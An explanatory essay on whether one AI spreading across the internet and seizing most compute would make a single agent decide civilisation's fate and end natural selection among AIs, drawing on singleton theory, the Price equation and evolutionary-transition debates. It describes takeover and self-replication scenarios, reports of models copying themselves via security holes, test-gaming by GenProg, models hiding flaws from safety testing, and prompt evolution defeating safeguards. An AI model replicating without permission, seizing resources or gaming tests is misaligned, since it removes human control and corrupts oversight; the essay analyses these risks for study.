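# Would one AI spreading across the internet put civilisation's fate in the hands of a single agent, and would that be unlike past evolution?

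## What does the argument say?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how many AI systems will matter. Some expect many systems to compete for users, money and hardware, and use evolutionary biology to predict the results. Others expect one system to get so far ahead that the competition ends. The argument that one AI could take over the world's computers is a version of the second view. Besides the familiar conclusion that such an AI would be dangerous, it leads to a less familiar one about evolution, that natural selection would no longer operate in a world with only one AI.

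In this scenario, an AI system becomes able to copy itself between computers over the internet. It spreads to machines that nobody gave it and stays on them. It gains control of most of the hardware that can run an advanced AI before any other AI has done the same. Its copies all work towards the same goals. Because banks, power grids and armies depend on computers, controlling the computers also lets it steer what happens outside them. No other AI is then left to compete with it, and this one system determines civilisation's future.

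Nearly every sentence of that story could turn out false, and some of its words need pinning down before anyone can check.

### Compute, weights and copies

Compute means processing power, especially that of the specialised chips that run large AI models. A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set through very expensive training. The weights are then stored in files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. Each running instance is a copy with its own memory and task. One set of weights can run as thousands of copies at once, and adding a copy takes more machine time but no more training.

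An AI spreads to a new machine only when its weights arrive there and a copy starts running. Weights achieve little on an office laptop too weak to run them. The argument is therefore about machines that can run the AI, and the resource worth taking is compute rather than disk space.

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue goals. This definition doesn't settle whether a thousand copies of one model are one agent or a thousand, and the argument relies on an assumed answer.

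### What a singleton is

The usual name for the end state is "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

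A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, so a single AI in charge of everything is only one kind among many. Bostrom also allows for a moral code, provided that it spread everywhere, enforced itself and coordinated behaviour tightly enough. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton can contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so there may still be a great deal of competition at lower levels.

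### When natural selection applies

The evolutionary half of the argument rests on three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, which Hendrycks (2023) applied to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and different variants must multiply at different rates.

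Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a coding assistant, 50 from weights A and 50 from slightly different weights B. B finishes more jobs, so each month the company doubles the number of Bs and keeps the number of As the same. After one month there are 50 As and 100 Bs, so B's share has risen from half to two-thirds. After two months it is four-fifths. All three conditions hold, and nobody had to intend for B to take over.

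Hendrycks points out that the general formula for this kind of change, the Price equation, contains no reference to genetics or biology. In its usual form it reads

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is the value of some trait, *w* is the number of copies that each member leaves in the next round (including itself, if it survives), and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, which is how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more copies. The second measures how far members of the next round differ from the members they came from. If each B scores 1 and each A scores 0, the covariance in the first month is 0.25 and the average *w* is 1.5. The first term is therefore one-sixth, which equals the rise in B's share from a half to two-thirds.

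If every A is deleted, all the remaining copies score 1. The trait no longer varies, so the first term drops to zero however many more Bs the company starts. The average can then change only through the second term, for instance if the system rewrites all its copies in the same way. The evolutionary conclusion of the single-AI argument is that the first term would end up at zero for the whole world.

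### The argument in steps

The version below is a reconstruction from several authors, and the wording belongs to none of them.

1. An AI can copy itself to any suitable machine.
2. One system could take most of the world's compute before others do.
3. Its copies would act as one agent.
4. Control of compute would give control of events.
5. No rivals would then remain for selection to act on.

The argument has two separate conclusions: that the change is not evolutionary, and that the outcome depends on what a single agent does.

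Support for the premises is scattered. On self-copying, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, report that current AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, discusses an idea close to the premise about compute. He describes two routes by which one system could gain a decisive advantage, which he defines as having effective countermeasures to every possible move by its opponents. One is to control the majority of computational resources, and the other is to keep rebuilding its own hardware and so enlarge an early lead exponentially. He is sceptical of the compute route because he thinks it has to meet many stringent conditions.

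The idea that copies would act together appears in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), which says that the parts of an AI, unlike humans, can all share the goals of the whole system at all times. The closest argument about control of events is a thought experiment in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, in which a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet tries to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Anyone who would worry about them, it argues, should also worry about a large set of AIs without bodies. This is an argument that many AIs would be dangerous, and it supports a conclusion about one agent only if the many act as one. The last step comes from Bostrom, who thinks an agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI could use its superiority to stop others from catching up.

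Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar takeover story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a single leading AI called Sable. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, a page that accompanies the book, they say their best guess is that one system will cross a gap in ability and pull ahead. They also say that a story with several AIs would have been harder to write. They allow that competing companies might instead improve their AIs at the same pace.

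The five premises describe what an AI could do, but the conclusions also require it to try. The standard reason to expect that it would is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a capable system would pursue them whatever else it wanted. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), notes that most people who imagine an AI takeover rely on this idea rather than on natural selection, and he considers its assumptions about intelligence and motivation contested. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* raises a more specific doubt: an AI with several objectives has to weigh many considerations, and the action that scores best overall may not be the one that helps it control the world. In Hendrycks's account, the motive comes instead from competition among many AIs,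 which favours the ones that seek power. A defender of the single-AI argument can use this explanation only for the period before the takeover, while competitors still exist.

### Which premises each conclusion needs

The two conclusions lean on different premises, and either could be true without the other.

| Premise | "The change is not evolutionary" | "The outcome hangs on one agent" |
|---|---|---|
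| 1. Self-copying | Only as a route to most of the compute | Only as a route to most of the compute |
| 2. One system takes most compute | Depends on it | Depends on it, unless the agent gains control some other way |
| 3. Copies act as one agent | Depends on it | Depends on it |
| 4. Compute gives control of events | Depends on it, unless the AI already holds all compute | Depends on it |
| 5. No rivals for selection | Depends on it | Does not depend on it |

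The entry for control of events in the evolutionary column reflects the difference between "most" and "no rivals". If one AI holds nine-tenths of the world's compute, the remaining tenth can still run other AIs. These differ from one another and people go on copying them at different rates, so selection continues among them and between them and the large one. To have no rivals, the leading AI must keep everyone else off the remaining chips and stop anyone from building new ones, which takes power over factories, electricity and people. The claim that no rivals would remain is thus hardly a separate premise, since it follows from the earlier premises if all of them hold in a strong form.

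The argument depends most on the assumption that the copies act as one agent, because both conclusions fail without it. If the copies diverge, they become rivals. Any difference that is passed to later copies and affects how often they run would restore Lewontin's conditions for natural selection within what looked from outside like a single system. The outcome would then depend on a struggle among many agents.

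Either conclusion can be true without the other. If an AI occupied every advanced chip on Earth but people controlled the power switches, there would be no selection among AIs, because no others would exist. Yet the AI would not decide the future, because people could shut it down whenever they liked. Bostrom's note provides examples of the reverse case, in which a single agency decides everything that matters while evolution continues under it. A machine singleton might run evolutionary algorithms within itself to increase its internal diversity, and a singleton of any kind could deliberately change which traits lead to more offspring in the population beneath it.

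Because of that second case, the evolutionary conclusion can apply only at the top level, where no process selects between the singleton and an alternative to it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) equates Darwinian evolution in AI systems with selection among existing model or agent variants, so a singleton that bred variants in-house would still be using Darwinian evolution. The conclusion also applies only after the takeover, since selection among competing AIs may well have produced the singleton.

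The conclusion that a single agent would decide civilisation's fate does not imply that the future will go well or badly. Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, though a bad one would make a whole civilisation go bad. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that with only one singleton there is only one attempt at alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals that people want it to have, and a failed attempt is final. Hendrycks describes a good outcome in a fictional story about a laboratory called OpenMind. Its algorithm dominates the field as Google dominates search, its researchers happen to be trustworthy, and their intentions shape most or all human-level AI. He considers this highly improbable.

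### Where the opponents get off

Most writers who apply evolution to AI do not accept the scenario, and they mainly dispute the number of AIs. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, is about systems that themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, which requires a population. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on that paper, describes the present situation as an ecosystem of machines and humans rather than a single AI. In *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion essay for Scientific American, Bush (2023) expects independent, self-improving machines to obey the same evolutionary laws as bacteria, animals and plants. The danger in his example depends on there being two nation-states run by AI, one devoted to the pleasure of its human population and the other to acquiring resources. He expects the second to grow stronger and perhaps absorb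 the first.

Hendrycks objects that the picture of a nearly omnipotent AI escaping the laboratory and suddenly controlling the world tends to assume an almost overnight leap in ability, with no earlier spread of other AI agents. He finds it more reasonable to expect many useful AIs, as there are now, that multiply and gradually improve. His reply depends on there being many AIs, because he treats variation as a necessary condition for natural selection and grants that unprecedented global coordination could thwart selection by preventing competitive struggles. If he were wrong about the number of AIs, his own premises would commit him to the conclusion that a single AI's spread would be unlike past evolution.

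## Why do some biologists compare AI to earlier evolutionary transitions?

Writers who expect many AIs rather than one have taken two ideas from biology, natural selection and major transitions. A major transition is a rare event in evolution that reorganises either the units that reproduce or the way information passes from one generation to the next. Open Forum counts seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Some biologists suspect that AI could bring about another.

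The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the idea of evolutionary transitions in 1995. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their list, which begins with self-copying molecules that came to share a compartment. Separate genes then joined into chromosomes, and DNA and protein took over from RNA, which had done the work of both. Then came complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, colonies such as those of ants, and human societies.

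Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major evolutionary transitions was based mainly on changes in how life stores and transmits information, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They also noticed that units able to reproduce alone before a transition could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. Human language, which is on the list, changed how information travels, but people went on having children of their own and did not become parts of a larger organism. Critics complained that the list lacked unity, and later work has concentrated on cases where independent units became a new individual. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, describes such an individual as a stable, distinct thing whose interdependent parts act together towards common reproductive goals, with little conflict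 among them.

Szathmáry has kept the wider sense. His later list of seven transitions still ends with human societies with language, according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*. The microbiologist Paul Rainey is interested instead in transitions that create a new unit for selection to act on. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he separates these from transitions that only change how information is passed on. Two biologists who both call AI a possible major transition can therefore be making quite different claims.

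### The eukaryotic cell

Animals, plants and fungi are made of eukaryotic cells, which keep most of their DNA in a nucleus. The first of these cells most likely arose when a bacterium came to live inside a microbe from another group, the archaea. Both had previously lived and reproduced on their own. The bacterium's descendants, mitochondria, still contain remnants of bacterial DNA but can no longer live outside a cell.

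Natural selection could produce this arrangement only if many such partnerships existed and varied. Presumably, the bacteria in some multiplied so fast that they weakened the host, while in others they kept pace with it. Hosts in the second group would have left more descendants, and their bacteria would have spread with them. The partners also came to do different work. Mitochondria now release most of a cell's usable energy, and the nucleus holds most of the genes that both need.

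The interests of mitochondria and the cell still don't fully coincide. A mitochondrion that copies itself faster than its neighbours gains a larger share of the cell, even if the cell suffers. Sex makes this worse, because mitochondria from two parents could compete inside one offspring. In most species only one parent passes them on, and Bourke lists this as what brought the conflict under control.

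Rainey reports an experiment that shows how selection among partnerships can overcome competition inside them. The experimenters put equal numbers of two bacterial strains, which differed only in that one glowed green and the other red, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 wells and threw out the rest, then used each survivor to start two new wells with about 100 cells apiece. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells with the most even mixture, both strains survived.

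The bacteria had not become dependent on each other by the end. The mixture stayed even because people kept discarding the uneven wells, an arrangement Rainey calls a scaffold. He predicts that with enough further rounds, the strains would evolve ways to keep the mixture even themselves, and the scaffold could then be removed.

### Multicellular bodies

A multicellular body starts from one cell whose offspring stay attached instead of drifting off. Most of them give up having descendants of their own. Skin and muscle cells die with the body, and only the germline, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, can contribute to the next generation. It looks like a bad bargain for a muscle cell, and biologists explain it with Hamilton's rule. In the form that Bourke uses, helping spreads when

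$$b\,r_{\text{sib}} > c\,r_{\text{off}}$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra siblings its help makes possible, and the two values of *r* are the helper's genetic relatedness to its siblings and to its offspring. In a body grown from a single cell, every cell is a genetic copy of every other, so both values of *r* equal 1 and the rule requires only that *b* exceed *c*. A cell that gives up two offspring so that three more sister cells can form increases the number of copies of its genes.

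Bourke therefore sees no conflict at the origin of multicellular life. The earliest clusters were small, and few cell divisions meant few mutations. Conflict came later, as bodies came to have more cells and some of them mutated. A cell that keeps dividing despite signals to stop outcompetes its neighbours and forms a tumour, so larger bodies needed ways to restrain such cells. A tumour normally dies with its host, because each new body starts again from one cell. But *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that pass between animals and have evolved as separate lineages for many generations.

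Selection among whole bodies needs a population of bodies, so biologists have to explain how loose clumps of cells could have become such a population. Rainey offers an answer in a thought experiment about a pond with reeds. Each reed gives cells a place to form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Mats eventually grow too heavy and sink. A cell from a surviving mat can then settle on the empty reed and start a new mat that resembles the one it came from. The mats now vary, die and leave offspring, although no cell in the pond has any inherited ability to build a body. Mats whose cells grow more slowly but make stronger glue last longer and colonise more reeds. Rainey notes that laboratory populations have evolved life cycles of the expected kind, in which cells that form mats alternate with cells that disperse.

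Members of an insect colony can have conflicting interests even though they are related. In many bees, ants and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. Workers in some species stop one another from reproducing, which biologists call worker policing. Policing keeps the colony productive despite such conflicts.

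The biologist David Queller named the two ways such unions can form. A fraternal transition joins relatives, such as the cells of a body or the sisters in a hive. An egalitarian transition joins unrelated partners, as in the eukaryotic cell. The distinction matters because Hamilton's rule multiplies the benefit of helping by relatedness, so when relatedness is zero, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour one partner becoming sterile for the other's sake. Unrelated partners must both keep reproducing, so they stay together only if something ties each one's success to the other's.

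### Competition and selfish traits

The recent debate about AI and evolution goes back to Hendrycks, who worries about the traits that competition would spread. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps spread an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother then becomes ready to mate sooner. Lions with a gene for kindness to all cubs would have fewer cubs of their own, and the gene would soon disappear.

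Hendrycks expects something similar among the AIs that companies and armies use. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of an agent told not to break it, plus some profitable illegal ones. Firms that use the looser rule earn more, and others copy them. Supervision weakens at the same time. If an advertising agent makes no mistakes for a year, checking its work looks like a waste of money, and the firm may then give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could pass in minutes, so a population might change drastically within a year.

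How far this goes depends on what the people doing the selecting can see. If courts and customers discover most illegal acts and punish them heavily, an agent following the looser rule loses more than it gains, and competition favours the law-abiding agent. In Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, the web browser, competition removed a bad trait that users could see. Internet Explorer lost its users because pages visibly broke, despite Microsoft's efforts to force it on them. The argument is most convincing for traits that bring an advantage while staying hidden from users.

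### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues introduced new terms to the debate. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control, and variants succeed by being good at spreading.

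AI developers already work like breeders. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an account of the paper in The Brighter Side of News, mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, two methods that improve a model's written instructions through repeated variation and selection. The same approach has also found prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

Breeding can produce results that experimenters don't want even when they control all reproduction. The essay *The artificial life lesson* gives three examples from GenProg, a tool that repairs software by evolving variants of it. Asked to fix a sorting program, GenProg made it return an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In another case, it deleted the file that held the correct answers, and every program then got a perfect score. When the test limited processor use, GenProg produced a program that slept forever.

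Müller and colleagues also worry that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it to avoid control, whereas farmers have selected animals for milk, meat and coat, which don't help them escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, presents this as the main difference between AI and livestock. It adds that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for whatever gets around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

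Their evidence about ecosystems comes largely from artificial life, a field that studies self-copying programs. More than 30 years ago, the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a digital world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. He set no goal for them. Some programs lost their copying instructions and became parasites that used their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs appeared next, followed by cheats that invaded them.

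Avida, a later system, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for performing logic tasks. It also produced adaptation, conflict and increasing complexity. When hosts and parasites evolved together in Avida, their struggle repeatedly led to more complex functions. More recently, *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026) found that the tasks set by a digital environment changed how programs copied themselves, and that spontaneous copying changed how programs evolved to solve those tasks.

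These experiments are good evidence that parasites and cheats can arise without anyone designing them, and without chemistry. They are weaker evidence about how likely AI is to end up in such a world. Ray designed Tierra for programs that copy themselves, and people kept its computers running. In Avida, copying was automatic, but the experimenters decided which tasks earned a reward. Most importantly, the programs were tiny and untrained, whereas a language model would enter an ecosystem with habits that its developers had worked hard to instil.

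An AI lineage might evolve much faster than anything in Tierra. Living things mostly have to wait for a lucky mutation, but a model could write what it has learned back into its weights and pass on the result. It could also incorporate parts of other models, or search public code for a function it lacks. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

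Such a lineage could do harm without being very intelligent. The rabies virus alters the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it to spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes whose photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, unintentionally made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, and the institute warns in its statement that an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert some of the resources people need to survive.

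### Would it be a major transition?

Müller and colleagues see early signs of an evolutionary transition in AI. AI systems are becoming more complex, and teams of agents have begun to work as larger units. Developers now pass on changes as small add-on sets of weights or as recipes for merging models, which Müller and colleagues treat as new forms of heredity. Open Forum replies that such things also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution and are not yet evidence of a transition, though it grants that an entirely new realm of intelligent life would count as one.

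Most of these signs fit the wider sense of the term. Merging two models changes how information passes on, but the original models can still run and spread separately, so neither has lost the ability to reproduce alone. A team of agents comes closer to the narrower sense, and would meet it if whole teams produced offspring teams and their members could no longer spread outside them.

Szathmáry and his co-authors don't claim that the transition has happened. According to The Brighter Side of News, they name two thresholds that AI has yet to cross. The first is self-maintenance: a living cell obtains its own energy and repairs itself, while AI relies on people for electricity, replacement parts and buildings. The second is open-ended evolution, which the International Society for Artificial Life broadly describes as evolution that never settles into a single stable state. Müller and colleagues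 think that people still limit this kind of evolution in AI through deployment policy, by deciding which systems may run, where and for how long.

Companies could remove the limits on open-ended evolution by changing their rules, perhaps quickly. The other threshold, self-maintenance, would require AI to run power stations and chip factories, or to have people run them on its behalf. That may be less demanding than it sounds, because parasites flourish without being able to maintain themselves, and so did the parasitic programs in Tierra.

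### Domesticated or feral

Maarten Boudry accepts that evolution could make AI dangerous, but denies that present methods are doing so. His argument, which he first developed with fellow philosopher Friederich in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), starts from domestication. According to Human Progress, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. An animal that escapes and breeds freely is feral, and house cats are somewhere in between. Breeders usually don't let dogs that attack people reproduce, so dogs have become friendly even though selection among them was often ruthless. By this standard, today's AIs are domesticated, since companies, regulators and customers all push for obedient and helpful systems.

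The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates the disagreement. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests whether the new version can do something useful. The agents also get better at modifying their own code. Müller and colleagues regard this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that success depends on two coding tests chosen by people, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. He seems right about this system, which is a highly automated kind of breeding that people can turn off.

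Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a harder case. Müller and colleagues argue that these models are easy to copy and modify, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, then a social media platform for whatever keeps people watching, and a criminal for skill at breaking into computers. They think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that it looks like farming with many farmers. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central plan, and the result was variety rather than a single selfish type. If a criminal breeds a harmful AI, the harm comes from the criminal's purposes, much as the harm of cigarettes comes from the companies that designed them to be addictive.

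A thief who breeds an AI to spread unnoticed is still choosing its traits. The result is less reassuring, because the AI would have many of the traits that wild selection produces and would not be docile when the next person lost control of it. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, points out that domestication is not always a one-way process.

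Boudry also rejects the idea that selection for intelligence weakens control. Programmers have selected chess computers for strength over decades, and programs that far outplay every grandmaster are no harder to control than the early ones. He thinks a drive to dominate must come from either programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example supports the narrow point that skill at a task need not bring ambition. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it had no way of becoming harder to control, unlike agents that write software and operate computers.

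Müller and colleagues answered Boudry in July 2026. They mainly argue that even a careful breeder can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports them. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten, while a million tasks in ordinary use would produce about a hundred failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently, since people bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. That is a fair reply about ignorance, but the comparison is weaker on how much harm a mistake can do, because a flawed model, unlike a badly bred dog, can act in a million places at once.

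They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive behaviour already emerges from training and gives AI leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to copy itself with heritable differences. Boudry thinks that a language model only imitates deceivers it has read about. He argues that deception in biology benefits the deceiver's own reproduction, whereas a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That last claim is doubtful, because a model that hides a flaw during safety testing goes on to run in many copies, while one that shows the flaw is retrained. This gives hidden flaws a selective advantage, although nobody has shown how large it is. In Boudry's favour, laboratories select against deception whenever they find it.

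In discussing how close the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite tests in which language models exploited security holes to copy themselves to other machines without permission. They say this opens the way to evolution but is not yet evolution itself. Their original paper had asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for a very long time. Müller and colleagues reply that he misread the comparison, which was about dangers that people knew of beforehand and could have regulated. Because society could collapse, they want policy to address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that such a rule ignores what people lose by giving up a technology. His main example is nuclear power, where he thinks excessive caution led to many deaths from fossil fuel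 pollution.

The two sides still want much the same thing done. Boudry would ban the release of self-copying AI, and he expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. He also agrees that it would then be very hard to get rid of. In Quillette he notes that centuries of effort have eradicated just one human infectious disease, smallpox. Unlike the other side, he expects a long contest between feral AIs and their pursuers, as with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe.

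Measurement could settle part of the dispute. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking of any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" An assessor would check whether the system can start new instances without help, and whether its memories, tools or code persist in them. The assessor would also check whether the system produces variation, whether any pressures favour some variants over others, and whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. A system that met only some of these conditions could be powerful and still not evolve. Rana and Singh do not apply the checks to any existing system, so their letter does not show whether Boudry or his opponents are nearer the truth.

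### A merger of humans and AI

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that people and AI, rather than evolving separately, could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on the combination. This would be a major transition in the narrow sense, and an egalitarian one because the partners are unrelated. The eukaryotic cell is the model for such a transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labour in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

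Rainey had worked out a mechanism two years earlier. Suppose that everyone carries an AI device that affects how well they survive and how many children they have. Each child receives its own device at birth, with algorithms copied from its parents' devices, so it inherits both their genes and their AI. Some combinations of person and device leave more descendants than others, so there is heritable variation among the pairs for selection to act on. At first society would have to impose the arrangement, as the experimenters imposed the choice of wells. Over time, selection would favour people and devices that work well together, until they depended on each other and the rule was no longer necessary. Rainey thinks a transition like this could happen soon, and he worries that someone could engineer it with bad intentions.

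The Max Planck Institute points to some early signs. AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can reach, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. A merger would need this influence and dependence, but it would also need inheritance, which is missing. If parents, children and neighbours all use the same public chatbot, families don't differ in their AI, so selection can't favour one family's AI over another's. A human generation also takes decades, whereas companies now replace their leading models within months. The inherited algorithm would have to last far longer than any current product for differences between families to have an effect.

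Rainey has since described other routes, including one in which AI shapes human evolution without reproducing itself. Two of his routes could produce a new evolutionary individual. In one, AI lineages that already copy themselves partner with people. In the other, AI becomes part of how each child develops and is passed down much as language is. Even then, the combination of people and AI might not think or choose as one, just as a beehive reproduces as a unit without necessarily having a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation would turn an evolutionary individual into a cognitive one.

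### Many reproducing units

All these accounts require a population. For Hendrycks and for Müller and colleagues, its members are AIs. For Rainey and Hochberg, they are pairs of people and machines. Boudry's account involves domesticated AIs, and a breeder needs several animals to choose among.

This requirement remains even after a biological transition is complete. Competition moves up a level, from cells to bodies, and the new individuals still have rivals of their own kind. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that older forms persist too. Bacteria and other single-celled organisms, for example, still live alongside animals. The green and red bacteria stayed together only because the experimenters had 60 wells and could discard half of them, a choice they would not have had with a single well.

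## Why would expansion by one AI break the comparison?

The single-AI argument's claim about evolution depends on the Price equation, whose selection term falls to zero once only one kind of AI is left. It is less clear how much a zero selection term rules out.

### Three AIs, then one

Without fractions, the equation reads

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

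Here *z* is again a trait, and *w* is fitness, the number of copies that a member leaves in the next round. A workshop report, *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, describes the two terms on the right as a change in the proportions of the different kinds of individual and a change in the individuals themselves. The last term gives more weight to members with more successors.

Suppose that three AIs devote 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of their effort to expansion, and leave 1, 2 and 3 copies in each round. Average effort is 0.5 and average fitness is 2. The covariance between effort and fitness is the average of their products (0.2, 1.0 and 2.4) minus the product of their averages, or 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If every copy is exact, the last term is zero, and dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a rise of 0.1 in average effort, from 0.5 to 0.6. Averaging the six copies directly (one at 0.2, two at 0.5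 and three at 0.8) also gives 0.6.

Now suppose that engineers make each new copy 0.05 less expansive than the one before. The last term becomes −0.1 and cancels half of the covariance, so average effort rises only to 0.55.

With exact copying, the average rises by 0.1 in the first round, 0.071 in the second and 0.045 in the third. After ten rounds, the most expansive AI makes up 98 per cent of all copies and the average barely moves. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) gives a version of the equation that explains the slowdown. The covariance equals the variance of the trait, which measures how much members differ, multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best relates fitness to the trait. At the start, the variance is 0.06 and the slope is 3⅓, which again gives 0.2. The slope stays the same from round to round, but the variance shrinks as one kind replaces the others.

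If only the third AI remains, the variance and covariance are both zero. If its effort then rises from 0.8 to 0.9, either the AI has changed itself or someone has changed it.

None of this predicts what an AI will do, because the equation follows from definitions alone. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. A definition is enough for the single-AI argument, since the claim at issue is about what counts as selection.

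Gardner points out that selection, under this definition, doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources, only lineages that grow at different rates. Selection among AIs would therefore occur if three of them spread through empty data centres at different rates without ever meeting, but not if a single AI had to fight people for every server.

### A line with no branches

Rainey describes an AI that changes without reproducing, though his version involves no takeover. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* sets out three routes. In the first, powerful AI systems coordinate or regulate human affairs and persist indefinitely, which he calls persistence without descent. Such a system gathers information from its users, its developers retrain it, and the improvements carry over into the next version. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit the description.

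He compares this kind of change to Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of traits acquired during life, and classes it as non-Darwinian. Müller and colleagues count the ability to change in this way among the dangers of evolvable AI. The two views are compatible, because self-improvement in a population supplies new variants for selection to act on, whereas a lone AI still improves but no selection follows.

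In Rainey's view, these systems mostly don't qualify as Darwinian individuals because they have no offspring. People remain the ones who reproduce, vary and pass on traits, even if AI changes which of them leave the most descendants. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only if they are paired with a particular AI architecture. Selection would then start to act on the combination of person and machine, but the combination would still not reproduce as a unit.

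The classification depends on treating successive versions as one enduring system, but each new version could also be called the child of the last. For a lone AI, the choice makes no difference to the Price equation, because the covariance is also zero when one parent has one successor.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies such chains of successors. Biologists usually model mutation as small, random and roughly reversible. Harris instead models all possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which each program designs its successors and no path leads back to an earlier program. In this model, people control fitness, meaning the computing resources they allocate to a program's successors.

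The simplest tree in the theory is a single line with no branches. Harris shows that fitness along this line can follow any course, including a steady decline to zero. In a population, a program that designed worse successors would lose ground to its rivals, but a program on a single line has no rivals. Selection would not correct a lone AI's other traits either, so it could become more expansive or lose all interest in expansion. Engineering limits would still apply, since an AI whose next version failed to run would come to an end.

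Harris has to add two conditions to guarantee improvement. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a fixed, nonzero chance of producing a locked copy that only clones itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest fitness of any reachable program, because a bad redesign no longer wipes out earlier versions. Old versions keep running beside new ones, so there is a population again. A lone AI could deliberately do the same to guard against its own decline, but it would then be breeding versions of itself.

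Harris assumes that people allocate the computers and that AIs neither communicate nor respond to one another. The first assumption fails once an AI takes over the computers. The result about the single line still holds, because it applies to any sequence of fitness values, whoever sets them.

### Degrees of Darwinism

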